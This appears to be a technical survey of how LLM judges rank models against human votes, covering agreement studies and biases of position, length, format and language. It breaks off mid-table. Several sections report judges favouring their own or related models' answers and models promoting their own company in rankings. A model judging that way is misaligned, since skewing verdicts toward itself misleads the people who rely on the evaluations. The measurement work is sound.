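A small bias in the judge can reverse the order of two closely matched models. If users prefer model A to model B in 52% of battles, a judge that agrees with them 60% of the time picks A in only 50.4%, so half a percentage point of favoritism toward B is enough to put B ahead.

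### Forty-eight judges against one human leaderboard

*JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024) was the first large test of judges as rankers of models. It tested 48 set-ups, made up of ten chatbots, each with four different sets of judging instructions, and eight reward models. Each set-up scored the answers of 63 models to 500 difficult prompts, and together they produced 1.5 million scores. The reference ranking was fitted to about 300,000 Chatbot Arena votes on hard English prompts and covered 59 of the models.

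The best set-up reached a tau of 0.83, which leaves about one pair in twelve in the wrong order. It was Qwen 2.5 72B, choosing among five labels from "very bad" to "very good". A reward model with 8 billion parameters scored 0.82, level with GPT-4o. The instructions mattered nearly as much as the choice of chatbot:

| What the chatbot had to do | Average tau |
|---|---|
| Give a score from 0 to 100 | 0.75 |
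| Choose one of five labels | 0.74 |
| Compare the answer with one from a fixed baseline | 0.71 |
| Say whether the answer is good (scored by the probability of "yes") | 0.68 |

The way of combining the scores, whether by averages, win rates or a Bradley–Terry fit, made no significant difference.

Gera and colleagues also measured two tendencies in judges that don't show up when verdicts are tested one at a time. One is decisiveness, which means turning a moderate human preference into a lopsided one. When people preferred a model in about 80% of battles, Llama 3.1 405B tended to prefer it in more than 90%. To measure this, the researchers fitted an S-shaped curve (the cumulative beta distribution, with both parameters equal to α) that converts human win rates into the judge's. The two rates are equal when α = 1, but when α = 2 the curve is 3x² − 2x³, where x is the human win rate, so 80%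 becomes about 90%.

The other habit is bias for or against particular models. For each model, Gera and colleagues took the difference between the judge's win rate and the human win rate against each opponent, after allowing for decisiveness, and averaged these differences. A judge's overall bias is the standard deviation of these averages across models. Most judges overrated Athene-70B, and many placed it first. They underrated an older version of GPT-4, which ranked 27th among humans but had a median rank of 38th among the judges.

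Across the 48 set-ups, more decisive judges tended to rank better (a correlation of 0.55 with tau) and more biased judges tended to rank worse (−0.56). Decisiveness and bias were unrelated to each other. This fits the arithmetic above, in which favoritism changes the order but stretching or shrinking every gap doesn't. It also agrees with Kargi and Salinas's finding that Soft-Elo, which corrects exaggerated gaps, barely changes the ranking. A decisive judge may even help someone who needs only the order, because wide gaps take fewer prompts to detect.

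The judges and the voters didn't see the same prompts, because Arena's release left out the text of its battles. The researchers used prompts designed to resemble Arena's, but some of the disagreement may come from the difference in prompts.

### The drop among similar models

The 59 models in that comparison ranged from weak to strong, which makes a high tau easier to reach. In *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested how well judges order models of similar strength. They had 12 judges rank 18 models and compared the results with Chatbot Arena's ranking. Then they recalculated tau using only pairs whose human ratings differed by less than a threshold, which they lowered step by step. They excluded pairs with overlapping human confidence intervals so that they wouldn't penalize a judge for missing differences that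 voters couldn't establish either.

Nearly every judge did much worse as the threshold fell. With GPT-4o as the judge and AlpacaEval's prompts, tau dropped by 0.25 once the remaining pairs were about 40 points apart. When GPT-4o simply picked the better answer, its tau over all pairs was 0.75. A drop of 0.25 from there would mean reversing one pair in four instead of one in eight. A 40-point gap corresponds to a 56% win rate for the higher-rated model, and it is larger than the gap between first and tenth place on Arena's text leaderboard in November 2026.

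Arena-Hard's harder prompts usually produced rankings closer to the human ranking than AlpacaEval's did. When GPT-4o picked the better of two answers, the Spearman correlation with the human ranking was 0.88 on AlpacaEval's prompts and 0.94 on Arena-Hard's. Most of the other combinations that Gao and colleagues tried also had higher correlations on Arena-Hard. But when Llama 3.1 70B scored answers one at a time and a Bradley–Terry fit combined the scores, the correlation was 0.88 on AlpacaEval and 0.72 on Arena-Hard. They also found that, on a fixed budget, judging more prompts gave better rankings than making more comparisons on each prompt.

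### A preregistered test on human-voted battles

In November 2026, Han and Kim published a study that avoids the mismatch between prompts. Their five judges evaluated 4,000 Chatbot Arena battles that people had voted on between April and July 2025. The battles covered nine models and 33 of the 36 possible pairs. Each judge saw every battle twice, with the order of the responses switched, and if it picked a different model each time, the result counted as a tie.

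The researchers preregistered the study, fixing their predictions, prompt and analysis before requesting any of the verdicts they report. Following the earlier literature, they predicted that the judges would agree poorly with single votes but rank the models well, with a median kappa below 0.6 and a median tau above 0.8. The median kappa was 0.22, as predicted, but the median tau was only 0.67.

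In 23 of the 33 pairs, the human votes had a statistically clear winner. The last two columns show how many of those 23 pairs also had a clear winner according to the judge, and how often it was the voters' choice:

| Judge | Kappa | Tau | Clear winner | Same as the voters' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.302 | 0.889 | 23 | 22 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.266 | 0.889 | 23 | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.217 | 0.667 | 19 | 17 |
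| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.202 | 0.667 | 17 | 15 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.052 | 0.167 | 14 | 7 |
| Majority vote of the five | 0.267 | 0.778 | 21 | 20 |

With so few models, tau can't separate random errors from biased ones, and Han and Kim found that random errors at each judge's own rate could have produced every tau in the table. The last two columns, however, show that GPT-6 Luna clearly preferred the voters' loser in seven pairs, which random errors would almost never cause.

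Anthropic's two larger models agreed with voters less than its small one did. Han and Kim suggest that larger models may give more weight to correctness and less to presentation than casual voters do, although they didn't test this. *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) offers some support. It compared people with three judges on 500 pairs of data-analysis reports. People chose the report with more figures 13% more often than the judges did on average, while the judges' explanations emphasized validation and consistent numbers. If Han and Kim are right, a judge with a lower tau could be the better critic even though it predicts Arena's leaderboard less well.

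### What a second provider's judge adds

A laboratory without human votes can repeat a comparison with a judge from another company and trust the result if the two judges agree. Han and Kim tested this with the three inexpensive judges, Haiku, Flash-Lite and Luna. On average, a clear result from one judge matched the voters' result 80% of the time. When two judges reached the same clear result, it matched 90% of the time.

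All of that gain came from catching Luna's mistakes. Haiku and Flash-Lite were each right on 22 of the 23 pairs and wrong on the same one, so checking one against the other added nothing. Luna and either of the others agreed on eight pairs and were right on seven. That is much better than Luna alone, but it left the other 15 pairs (65%) without a conclusion. If the laboratory had started with Haiku and used Luna as the check, it would have discarded 15 correct conclusions and still kept Haiku's only mistake. Without human votes, it could not have known that Luna was the poor judge.

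More verdicts wouldn't have made the poor judges accurate either. Han and Kim drew repeated samples of 25, 50 and 100 battles per pair and looked for the smallest sample size that gave the voters' overall result at least 95% of the time. For Haiku and Flash-Lite, 25 battles were enough on 22 of the 23 pairs. With human votes, eight pairs required 50 or more battles, because individual voters vary more than a judge does. But Sonnet didn't reach 95% at any sample size on six pairs, Opus on eight and Luna on 16.

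The three inexpensive judges also tended to disagree with voters on the same battles. Among the 2,351 battles in which all three picked a winner, they all contradicted the voter 15.8% of the time, compared with the 3.5% expected if their disagreements were independent. Similarly, in Arena's study of twelve judges, voters agreed with a unanimous panel only 60.6% of the time. This could mean that judges share blind spots, or that some votes were odd and any careful reader would have disagreed with them. With only one vote per battle, we can't tell which. Han and Kim think voter noise explains a good part of the shared disagreement, because single odd votes average out when results are combined for each pair of models, and at that level the three judges shared only one wrong conclusion.

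### Why the results look worse than earlier ones

The low kappas are not what sets this study apart. Kargi and Salinas's judges had kappas of 0.147 to 0.231, and their rankings still had Spearman correlations of at least 0.868 with the human one. In Han and Kim's study the median Spearman correlation was 0.783. (Kappa is also harsh on their judges. They left out battles that the voter called a tie but let the judges call ties, so every tie counted as a disagreement. A judge that called 15% of battles ties and matched the vote on all the rest would have a kappa of only 0.74.)

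The small number of models explains part of the difference, because a few reversed pairs change tau a lot when there are only nine models. The human order is also uncertain. Each model took part in about 890 battles, which by the usual rule of thumb gives its rating a standard error of about 13 points. Ten of the 33 pairs had no clear human winner, and a good judge could reverse several of those without being wrong about what most people prefer. Earlier studies used more varied models and leaderboards fitted to far more votes.

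The choice of judges matters at least as much. Luna ran with its reasoning turned off, and Han and Kim can't tell whether its poor result comes from the model or from that setting. Without Luna, the median tau rises to 0.778, still short of 0.8. Han and Kim had also planned to use a sixth judge, an open-weight model, but dropped it for practical reasons after seeing some of the results.

The contrast with JuStRank shrinks when we compare typical judges. The taus above 0.8 in that study come from the best of 48 set-ups, each with its best method of combining scores. The averages for the four kinds of instructions were between 0.68 and 0.75, hardly better than Han and Kim's median of 0.67. The weakest judge in Gao and colleagues' study, Llama 2 7B, ranked the models slightly backward on AlpacaEval's prompts, with a Spearman correlation of −0.13. So although the earlier work shows that good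 rankers exist, it doesn't show that an untested judge will be one of them.

Public benchmarks have the same weakness. On Arena-Hard, changing the judge moved Gemini 2.5 from second place to eighth, and from 230 rating points above the baseline to 6 below it.

### Rankings by accuracy

Builders can test a ranker without voters when the questions have known answers. *Correct Looks Better* (Remeli and Hardt, ICML 2026) did this with five benchmarks: MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond (difficult academic questions), GSM8K (school mathematics), BBH (mixed reasoning tasks) and SimpleQA (obscure facts). The researchers removed the answer options from multiple-choice questions, so the models had to write out their answers. A judge without the answer key then read pairs of answers and picked the one more likely to be correct. The researchers used a Bradley–Terry fit to turn these picks into a ranking of 10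 to 27 models, which they compared with the ranking by accuracy.

Tau was between 0.82 and 0.88 on four of the benchmarks when gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, was the judge. It was much lower on SimpleQA, at 0.56, which means 12 of the 55 pairs of models were in the wrong order. The study's headline figure, a Spearman correlation above 0.9, describes the other four benchmarks better than SimpleQA.

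SimpleQA is still the most interesting case, because most of the judges knew very few of the answers. The table shows results for each judge both when it compared pairs and when it graded each answer as right or wrong.

| Judge | Own accuracy on SimpleQA | Tau on SimpleQA, pairs | Tau on SimpleQA, grading | Average tau over five benchmarks, pairs | Average tau over five benchmarks, grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
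| o3 | 59.3% | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 9.6% | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.8% | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 4.9% | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Phi-4 | 4.5% | 0.16 | −0.48 | 0.60 | 0.03 |

Remeli and Hardt's evidence only partly supports their conclusion that comparing pairs is the safer choice when the judge may be weaker than the models it ranks. On SimpleQA, comparing pairs produced better rankings than grading for three of the four weak judges, but Phi-4's pairwise ranking was still close to random. Phi-4 did so badly at grading because it marked 77% of the "I don't know" answers as wrong, which lowered the rank of cautious models, whereas the reference ranking counted only attempted questions. The pairwise test left out "I don't know" answers, so the two methods were not tested on the same task.

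In about 58% of the comparisons, both answers were right or both were wrong, so correctness couldn't decide between them. Even on those pairs alone, the average tau with gpt-oss-20b was 0.68, compared with 0.80 on all pairs. One reason is echo, Remeli and Hardt's term for a fault in which a model repeats itself after its final answer. They took pairs of BBH answers without echo and added it artificially. The judge, o3, picked answer A 65% of the time before the change, 29% when echo was added to A, and 81% when it was added to B. Echo had no significant effect when only one of the two answers was correct.

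Weak models echo more often (in 98% of answers from a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters and none from GPT-4o), so penalizing echo happened to improve the ranking. It wouldn't help rank ten polished versions of one model, and a developer could raise a model's rank by fixing only the echo, without making any more answers correct.

The researchers also removed models whose accuracy was within one percentage point of another's, which makes the test easier. When they put these models back for GSM8K, increasing the total from 27 to 41, tau fell only from 0.85 to 0.82. The larger limitation is that every question had a right answer, so agreement with accuracy doesn't guarantee that a judge will order models correctly on requests for advice or a poem. The study also didn't include any models that had been tuned to win the comparisons.

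### What tests of single verdicts predict

Most public tests of judges and reward models check one decision at a time. RewardBench 2, for example, tests whether they can pick the best of four answers to a prompt. A high score suggests that a judge will choose well among several answers to similar prompts, but it is much weaker evidence of how the judge will rank models, because it doesn't show which models the errors affect.

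A more accurate judge can produce a worse ranking if its errors are concentrated on one model. If ten models meet equally often, each appears in a fifth of the battles. A judge that is right 90% of the time but makes all its errors against the best model gets half of that model's battles wrong, and could rank it near the bottom. A judge that is right 70% of the time with evenly spread errors would rank it first.

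Real judges are less extreme, but when Gera and colleagues compared their results with scores on the original RewardBench, better judges of single answers were not always better rankers. They warn that their instructions differed from RewardBench's, and that developers may have tuned reward models to do well on that test. Gao and colleagues removed the first complication by using the same prompts, answers and human verdicts, all from the AlpacaFarm dataset, to measure both skills. They ordered their judges by accuracy on single human verdicts, and again by how well the judges' rankings of models matched the human ranking. The two orders still differed substantially.

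The right test therefore depends on what the ranker will be used for. When Frick and colleagues used reward models to tune copies of Llama, a reward model's accuracy on single votes predicted the results far better than how well it ranked models. Someone choosing a training signal should look at tests of single verdicts, but building a leaderboard requires testing the judge on whole models.

### Prompt wording

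A judge's score on any of these tests depends on both the judge and its instructions. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) tested twelve judges on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages, including English and Yoruba. For each pair, a human annotator chose the better answer, or called a tie, on five criteria: relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. The researchers then gave the judges the same task in three wordings.

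Seven languages and five criteria give 35 combinations, and the same judge ranked first under all three wordings in only four of them. The average tau between the judge rankings from two wordings was 0.59. It fell to 0.47 without the three weakest judges, which came last under every wording.

Some of this reshuffling is probably noise. The languages other than English have only 86 to 200 pairs each, and with 200 pairs an accuracy of 60% has a standard error of about 3.5 points, which is more than the gap between many of the judges. Only one person annotated each pair, with another reviewing the work, so the researchers couldn't measure how often two annotators would have agreed. The rankings were steadier when results were averaged over the five criteria, and the two best prompt wordings for each language then gave the same top judge. Results from one prompt on one narrow task are therefore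 a poor basis for choosing between two good judges.

Agreement among the judges was again a poor proxy for agreement with people. The five best judges had an average kappa of 0.46 with each other and 0.28 with the annotators. In 8.9% of cases, all five agreed on a verdict and the annotator disagreed, most often because the judges picked a winner where the annotator saw a tie. A majority vote of the five scored slightly below the best single judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, much as the majority vote did in Han and Kim's study.

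Changing the answer format can reduce a judge's agreement with human rankings more than changing the prompt's wording. Gao and colleagues asked judges either to pick the better answer or to choose from a five-point scale from "much worse" to "much better". On AlpacaEval's prompts, Llama 3.1 70B's Spearman correlation with the human ranking was 0.90 when it picked the better answer and 0.50 with the scale. GPT-4 Turbo's correlation fell less, from 0.91 to 0.82. A laboratory that chooses its judge from a published table should rerun the test with the exact prompt and answer format it plans to use, and again each time it edits the prompt or the judge's developer updates the model.

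## Checking for favouritism and the pull of presentation

If a judge compares its own answers with another model's and picks its own 70% of the time, it may be biased, or its answers may be better that often. Self-preference is only the part of that 70% that quality doesn't explain. To measure it, researchers need independent evidence of which answer was better. They have used human votes, questions with checkable answers, and pairs of answers that other graders scored as equal.

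Hiding the models' names doesn't prevent favouritism. In 2024, *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* reported that GPT-4 and Llama 2 could to some extent tell their own text from text by other models or people. Among fine-tuned models, the better a model was at this, the more it favoured its own text.

### Judges against voters

In September 2026, Arena published an analysis of self-preference in AI judges. On average, the judges picked their own answers 70% more often than human voters picked those answers. For example, if voters chose a judge's answer in 30% of its battles, the average judge would choose it in 51%.

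Some of that gap may reflect taste instead of self-preference. Han and Kim's three inexpensive judges came from different companies but tended to disagree with voters on the same battles. If judges share preferences that many voters don't, a judge whose answers fit those preferences will pick its own answers more often than voters do, even if authorship plays no part.

Mikhailov and colleagues checked whether each judge favored answers from its own model or model family more than the annotators and unrelated control judges did. Nine of the twelve pairings of a judge with a related model showed self-preference. The effect was clearest for overall quality and naturalness, which depend more on taste than truthfulness does.

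Scores also need correcting for a judge's general leniency. A judge that gives its own answers 8 where people give them 6 is not favouring itself if it gives everyone else's answers two extra points as well. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, criticize earlier studies for assuming that models and people use a rating scale in the same way, and offer a statistical method that avoids the assumption.

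### Questions with a right answer

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, avoided human taste altogether. Eleven judges, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, compared their own answers with those of seven other models on math problems, factual questions and short programs. The judges saw each pair in both orders. The analysis then used the problems that exactly one of the two models had answered correctly, and calculated two figures for each judge:

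- **Legitimate self-preference:** of the times the judge picked its own answer, the share in which that answer was right.
- **Harmful self-preference:** of the times the other model was right, the share in which the judge picked its own answer anyway.

On the math problems, Qwen 2.5 72B scored 97% on legitimate self-preference and 86% on harmful self-preference. An invented example shows how both can be high. Suppose a judge and a rival model answer 200 problems and exactly one of them is right on each, the judge on 180 and the rival on 20. The judge picks its own answer on 175 of the 180 problems it got right and on 17 of the 20 it got wrong. It picked itself 192 times and was right in 175 of them, so its legitimate share is 91%. Its harmful share is 17/20, or 85%. A judge that always picked itself would still have a legitimate share of 90%, so the legitimate share mostly measures how good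 the model is at math. The harmful share measures how often the model misses its own mistakes.

Stronger models made fewer mistakes, but when their own answer was wrong, they were more likely to pick it anyway. In the example, the judge's verdicts give it a 96% win rate, when the true figure is 90%. Chen and colleagues found that judges picked their own wrong answers less often when they wrote out long reasoning before the verdict.

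### Bias or a hard question?

A judge that gets a problem wrong may also be unable to tell a right answer from a wrong one. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue that this inability explains much of the self-preference that has been measured. They tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge picks the substitute just as often, authorship did not affect its choice.

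They repeated four earlier studies in this way, using 16 models and nine datasets. On average, judges' uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference originally measured. In 44% of the experiments the corrected bias was zero or negative, and in half it was no longer statistically significant.

The correction matters least for the larger judges. These results are for AlpacaEval's open-ended prompts, where a panel of three other models decided which answer was worse:

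| Judge | Chance of picking its own worse answer | Excess over substitutes, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 49.8% | −0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 41.4% | −2.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37.6% | 4.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 24.9% | 9.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 22.3% | 11.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 43.5% | 22.9 |

The smallest judge chose almost at random. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen judge picked its own worse answer less than half as often, but more than half of those errors were specific to its own answers. The correction may also remove too much, because substitutes only had to match the judge's answer in being wrong or worse. Some may have come from related models, and subtracting the judge's errors on those would hide favoritism toward its own model family.

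A judge that guesses only narrows the gaps between models on a leaderboard, whereas one that favours its own answers can move its model up the ranking.

A judge's uncertainty can also inflate estimates of self-preference that compare its choices with voters'. If voters choose a judge's answers in 30% of battles and the judge picks at random, it chooses its own answers 50% of the time, or 67% more often than voters do. That is very close to Arena's figure of 70%. Arena's judges were surely not guessing every time, but the 70% can't all be attributed to self-preference without a control like the substitutes Roytburg and colleagues used. They also found little evidence that reasoning before the verdict reduces self-preference once the substitutes are taken into account, contrary to Chen and colleagues' result.

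### Pairs of equal quality

A fair judge should pick its own answer about half the time when the other answer is equally good. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, built pairs of equally good answers from 20 models' responses to 100 questions. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro graded every answer from 0 to 10 on five qualities, and two answers counted as equal if their average grades were within 0.25 points of each other. In one pair, both answers advised cleaning a showerhead by tying a bag of vinegar around it.

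Each model then judged pairs of answers that included its own. The researchers took the share of pairs in which it picked itself and subtracted a baseline that excluded its own answers, to remove the effects of position and general taste in style. A judge that picks at random would look fair on this test, so they admitted only models that could pick the better answer in at least 80% of pairs where the difference in quality was obvious.

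More capable models were not reliably fairer, and some of the best at recognizing quality strongly favoured their own answers. This matches the pattern among the Qwen judges, so choosing the strongest available judge does not protect against favouritism.

The weak point is the claim that the paired answers are equal in quality. The two graders' scores for the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the 0.25-point limit for treating two answers as equal, so some pairs must differ in quality. Three human experts grouped 1,000 answers by quality, and their groups matched the automatic labels for 79.8% of pairs in a sample chosen to be difficult. That is good agreement for close cases, but the experts still disagreed with about one label in five. The automatic grading cost $78, compared with an estimated $5,000 to $7,500 for human graders.

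### Relatives and students

Companies train successive models on similar data, so a judge may favor its relatives' answers for the same reasons it favors its own. A judge may also favor a model trained on the judge's output, a problem called preference leakage. Suppose the laboratory trained version 3 of its model on answers written by Claude and version 4 on answers written by GPT. A Claude judge may rate version 3 too highly because version 3 has picked up Claude's phrasing, layout and typical mistakes. A rule against models judging themselves would not prevent this, because neither version is Claude.

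The laboratory should therefore record which models wrote its training data and choose a judge from another company. The record will be incomplete, because training sets also pick up AI-written text from the web, and its source is often unknown. A judge from another company can also judge badly, as GPT-6 Luna did in Han and Kim's test.

Models can show favouritism even when they have no answers to read. Dubash and Friedler (2026), in *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations*, asked companies' models to rank AI providers for tasks such as coding and mathematics. The models placed their own company an average of 0.2 positions higher than benchmark scores justified, equivalent to moving it up one place in one of every five rankings. OpenAI's models showed the largest effect. A builder can prevent this by hiding the candidates' names, but a ranker such as ModelLens, which uses names to predict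 performance, would lose useful information.

### The order of the answers

Estimates of position bias vary widely. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, four judges had to pick a winner in 1,200 pairs, each shown in both orders. GPT-OSS-120B reversed its verdict in 24% of pairs and DeepSeek-V3.1 in 53%. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found position bias in both of its judges from 2024 but in none of its five from 2026. In that study, an effect counts as a bias only if it clearly changes more than 5 verdicts in 100 beyond what chance would change.

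The two studies used different judges and also measured different things. A judge that picks at random reverses its verdict in 50% of pairs when the answers are swapped, without preferring either position. A builder should therefore count the reversals that favor the first answer separately from those that favor the second. If 40% of pairs go to whichever answer comes first and 13% to whichever comes second, the judge has a position bias, but if the figures are 27% and 26%, the judge is guessing.

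How the software reads the verdict can also exaggerate the problem. Some programs save money by looking only at the probabilities for the first token the judge would write. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, examined 924 pairs in which the judge would not have started with its verdict. The verdict reversed in 89.7% of them when it was read from the first token, compared with 47.5% when the judge finished writing. Accuracy changed by less than a point in seven of ten conditions, so a builder who checked only accuracy would miss the distortion.

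The usual remedy for position bias is to run both orders and average the results. This cancels the advantage of being shown first but also shrinks the measured gaps between models. Suppose A's true strength exceeds B's by 0.4, and being shown first adds 1 to either model's strength. A wins σ(1.4) = 80% of battles when it comes first and σ(−0.6) = 35% when it comes second. The average is 58%, which implies a lead of 55 Elo points instead of the true 69. Adding a term for position to the Bradley–Terry fit avoids this shrinkage, provided the advantage is about the same for every pair.

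Reward models that score one answer at a time can't have position bias but can have others. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026), which tests judges for twelve kinds of bias, found that Skywork-Reward-V2, a strong 8-billion-parameter reward model, was highly susceptible to several.

### Length

Ten of the twelve judges in Mikhailov and colleagues' test chose the longer answer more often than the human annotators did. Soumik's *Judging the Judges* measured a preference for longer answers of 0.24 to 0.44 in Llama and two Gemini models, on a scale where zero means no bias. But GPT-4o was close to neutral, at −0.04, and Claude Sonnet 4 preferred shorter answers, at −0.12.

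Newer judges may have begun to penalise padding. When *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* padded the better of two answers, verdicts changed in 10 to 19 cases per 100 beyond chance for the five judges from 2026, compared with 4 for GPT-4o. Most of those changes probably went against the padded answer, since it was the better one. A length correction tuned on an older judge could therefore make a newer judge's ranking worse.

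The correction is a term added to the fit:

P(A beats B) = σ(θ_A − θ_B + γz)

In the simplest version, z is 1 when A's answer is longer and −1 when it is shorter. Suppose A wins 60% of its battles against B, which gives it a lead of 70 points. A's answer is longer in 80% of the battles, and A wins 65% of those and 40% of the rest. The fit gives γ = 0.51 and a difference in strength of 0.11, so at equal length A would win 53% of battles and lead by 19 points.

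Most of A's lead disappears, but the fit can't show whether voters or judges liked A's longer answers for their length or for the useful detail in them. The fit also needs battles in which A's answer was the shorter one, and some models rarely give the shorter answer. In Mikhailov and colleagues' Norwegian data, the GPT model's answers averaged 395 words and the Claude model's 137. Because the lengths overlap so little, the estimate of γ has to come mainly from other models.

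People may like longer answers too, so a builder who wants to reproduce human votes should remove only the part of the judge's length preference that exceeds the voters'. If the same battles give γ = 0.51 for the judge and 0.30 for voters, the correction should be 0.21. The excess can also be negative. On reports by data-analysis agents, Sun and colleagues found that people chose the wordier report 2.9 points more often than three judges did.

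### Format and tone

Format can matter more than length or order. Soumik's five judges had style biases of 0.10 to 0.76, mostly favoring answers with headings, lists and bold type over plain prose, while their position bias was at most 0.04.

*Auditing the Judge*, by researchers at Microsoft and Yonsei University, looks for such biases without a ready-made list. The method takes cases in which judges disagree with people and searches them for features that explain the disagreement. It then takes cases in which judges and people agree, rewrites an answer to add one of those features, and checks whether the verdict changes. EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* (2026) gives the results of the November 2026 version, which started from 1,830 disagreements:

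| Feature added to the answer | Average share of verdicts reversed |
|---|---|
| Comprehensive list | 28.6% |
| Focus on implementation | 19.6% |
| Professional tone | 15.4% |
| Technical jargon | 8.3% |
| Narrative structure | 7.9% |

For GPT-4o alone, the list format reversed 39.4% of verdicts, and changing the answer's length reversed 36.6% in a separate test. These figures may overstate the effect of presentation. Turning an answer into a comprehensive list can add content as well as bullets, and some verdicts on close pairs would change if the judge read the same answers again.

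The researchers also estimate how much each feature sways a judge and subtract that amount from its preference, without retraining the judge. This corrected only about 31.8% of the shifts. A builder can instead add the number of headings, lists and bold phrases to the Bradley–Terry fit, just as with length. That handles visible formatting but not tone, which is harder to count. Converting both answers to plain text before judging doesn't remove differences in tone either, and it penalizes answers that need a table.

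Another remedy is to have the judge compare the answers on one quality at a time, such as accuracy or clarity, instead of overall. Yang and colleagues found that this reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average, but it doesn't necessarily bring the verdicts closer to people's. When Mikhailov and colleagues used a separate request for each of their five criteria, agreement with annotators barely changed, and it fell for every judge that also had to explain its verdicts. Separate requests also require five calls to the judge instead of one.

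No remedy helps every judge. Soumik tried nine, and the best combination brought Gemini 2.5 Flash to 71.0% agreement with the reference labels, the highest of any set-up. That was slightly above Claude Sonnet 4, at about a fifteenth of the cost. The gains for GPT-4o and Gemini Pro were not statistically significant.

### Language

A judge can be biased in Hindi even if it is fair in English, but comparing its accuracy in the two languages is a poor test for this because the human labels also differ between languages. Mikhailov and colleagues' annotators called 95.1% of French pairs ties on naturalness, compared with 2.5% of Hindi pairs. On overall quality, they called 2.0% of Hindi pairs and 33.5% of Urdu pairs ties, although the two languages are closely related and both sets of annotators worked from the same 20 translated prompts. Much of that difference probably comes from the annotators'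 habits.

Always choosing the most common label was right 66.0% of the time, averaged over the languages, which was more often than eleven of the twelve judges. A judge may look weak in French mainly because it rarely calls a tie. Small judges sometimes failed to produce a readable verdict at all, and Phi-4-mini produced one only 62.7% of the time.

Builders should estimate the effects of position, length and format separately for each language. Otherwise a judge that overrates a company's Hindi answers and underrates its French ones will appear neutral. Collecting enough labels is difficult. The 86 Spanish pairs in this dataset, for example, are too few to detect most of these biases.

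### A check with judges from several companies

A builder with some human votes can look for favoritism by having judges from several companies decide the same battles. The software then calculates each company's win rate according to the voters and according to each judge. In this invented example, companies X, Y and Z meet equally often:

| Who decides | X's win rate | Y's win rate | Z's win rate |
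|---|---|---|---|
| Human voters | 50% | 55% | 45% |
| X's judge | 60% | 52% | 38% |
| Y's judge | 53% | 62% | 35% |
| Z's judge | 52% | 59% | 39% |

X's judge rates X 10 points higher than voters do. The other two judges also overrate X, by 3 and 2 points, so about 7.5 of the 10 points are specific to X's own judge. The same calculation gives 6.5 points for Y's judge. Z's judge rates Z 6 points lower than voters do, but the other two rate it 7 and 10 points lower, so Z's judge favors Z by 2.5 points relative to them.

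Because the three win rates in each row add up to 150%, a judge that favors its own company also lowers the others' win rates, which slightly exaggerates these figures. The builder can get a cleaner estimate by using only the battles between X and Y, with Z's judge as the control.

All three judges underrate Z, so changing the judge or averaging the three wouldn't fix this. Guessing can't explain the low ratings, because guessing would have moved Z's win rate toward 50%. Z may be underrated because its answers are shorter or plainer than the others. The builder can test this by adding length and format to the fit and checking whether the gap closes.

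If a judge and the voters disagree on a third of battles, as in Sun and colleagues' data, it takes about 510 battles per company to measure each gap between judge and voters to within 5 points. With that many battles, the 10-point gap for X's judge would be clear, but the 2.5-point gap for Z's judge could easily be due to chance.

The laboratory should group its ten versions by the model that wrote their training data rather than by company, since all ten come from the same one. One column would cover the versions trained on Claude's answers and another those trained on GPT's. If a Claude judge rates the Claude-trained group much higher than users do, and the other judges don't, the likely cause is preference leakage.

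## Ranking with few human labels or none

A laboratory with ten versions of a model can buy thousands of verdicts from a language-model judge for a few dollars, but it may get only a few hundred votes from its users. It can use those votes both to test the judge and to correct it. The standard technique for the correction is prediction-powered inference, which dates from 2023.

### Correcting a judge with 200 votes

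Suppose a judge compares version 7 with one opponent in 10,000 battles and picks version 7 in 60% of them. Users have voted on another 200 battles between the same two models. On those 200 labeled battles, the judge picks version 7 58% of the time and users pick it 50% of the time, so the judge is 8 points too generous. Subtracting 8 from 60 gives a corrected win rate of 52%. As a formula:

corrected win rate = judge's average over all battles + average of (human vote − judge's verdict) over the labeled battles

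If the labeled battles are a random sample, this figure is right on average, no matter how biased the judge is. A judge that always picked version 7 would give it a 100% win rate on both sets of battles, and the correction would bring the estimate back to the users' 50%.

The corrected figure can still be less precise than the votes alone. If the judge and the users disagree on 34% of the labeled battles, the 52% has a standard error of 4.1 points, while the users' 50% has one of only 3.5. The usual remedy is a weight λ that controls how much the judge counts:

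estimate = human average + λ × (judge's average over all battles − judge's average over the labeled ones)

Setting λ = 1 applies the full correction, and setting λ = 0 ignores the judge. The best λ is roughly the covariance of the human and judge verdicts divided by the variance of the judge's verdicts. Here λ is about a third, so the estimate is 50.7%, with a standard error of 3.3 points. The judge picked version 7 slightly less often on the 200 labeled battles than elsewhere, which suggests that those prompts were a little unfavorable to it, so the estimate moves up.

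With plenty of judge verdicts and the best λ, each human vote is worth 1 / (1 − ρ²) ordinary votes, where ρ is the correlation between human and judge verdicts. For two evenly matched models and a judge that favors neither, this gives:

| Judge agrees with the human vote | Value of 200 human votes |
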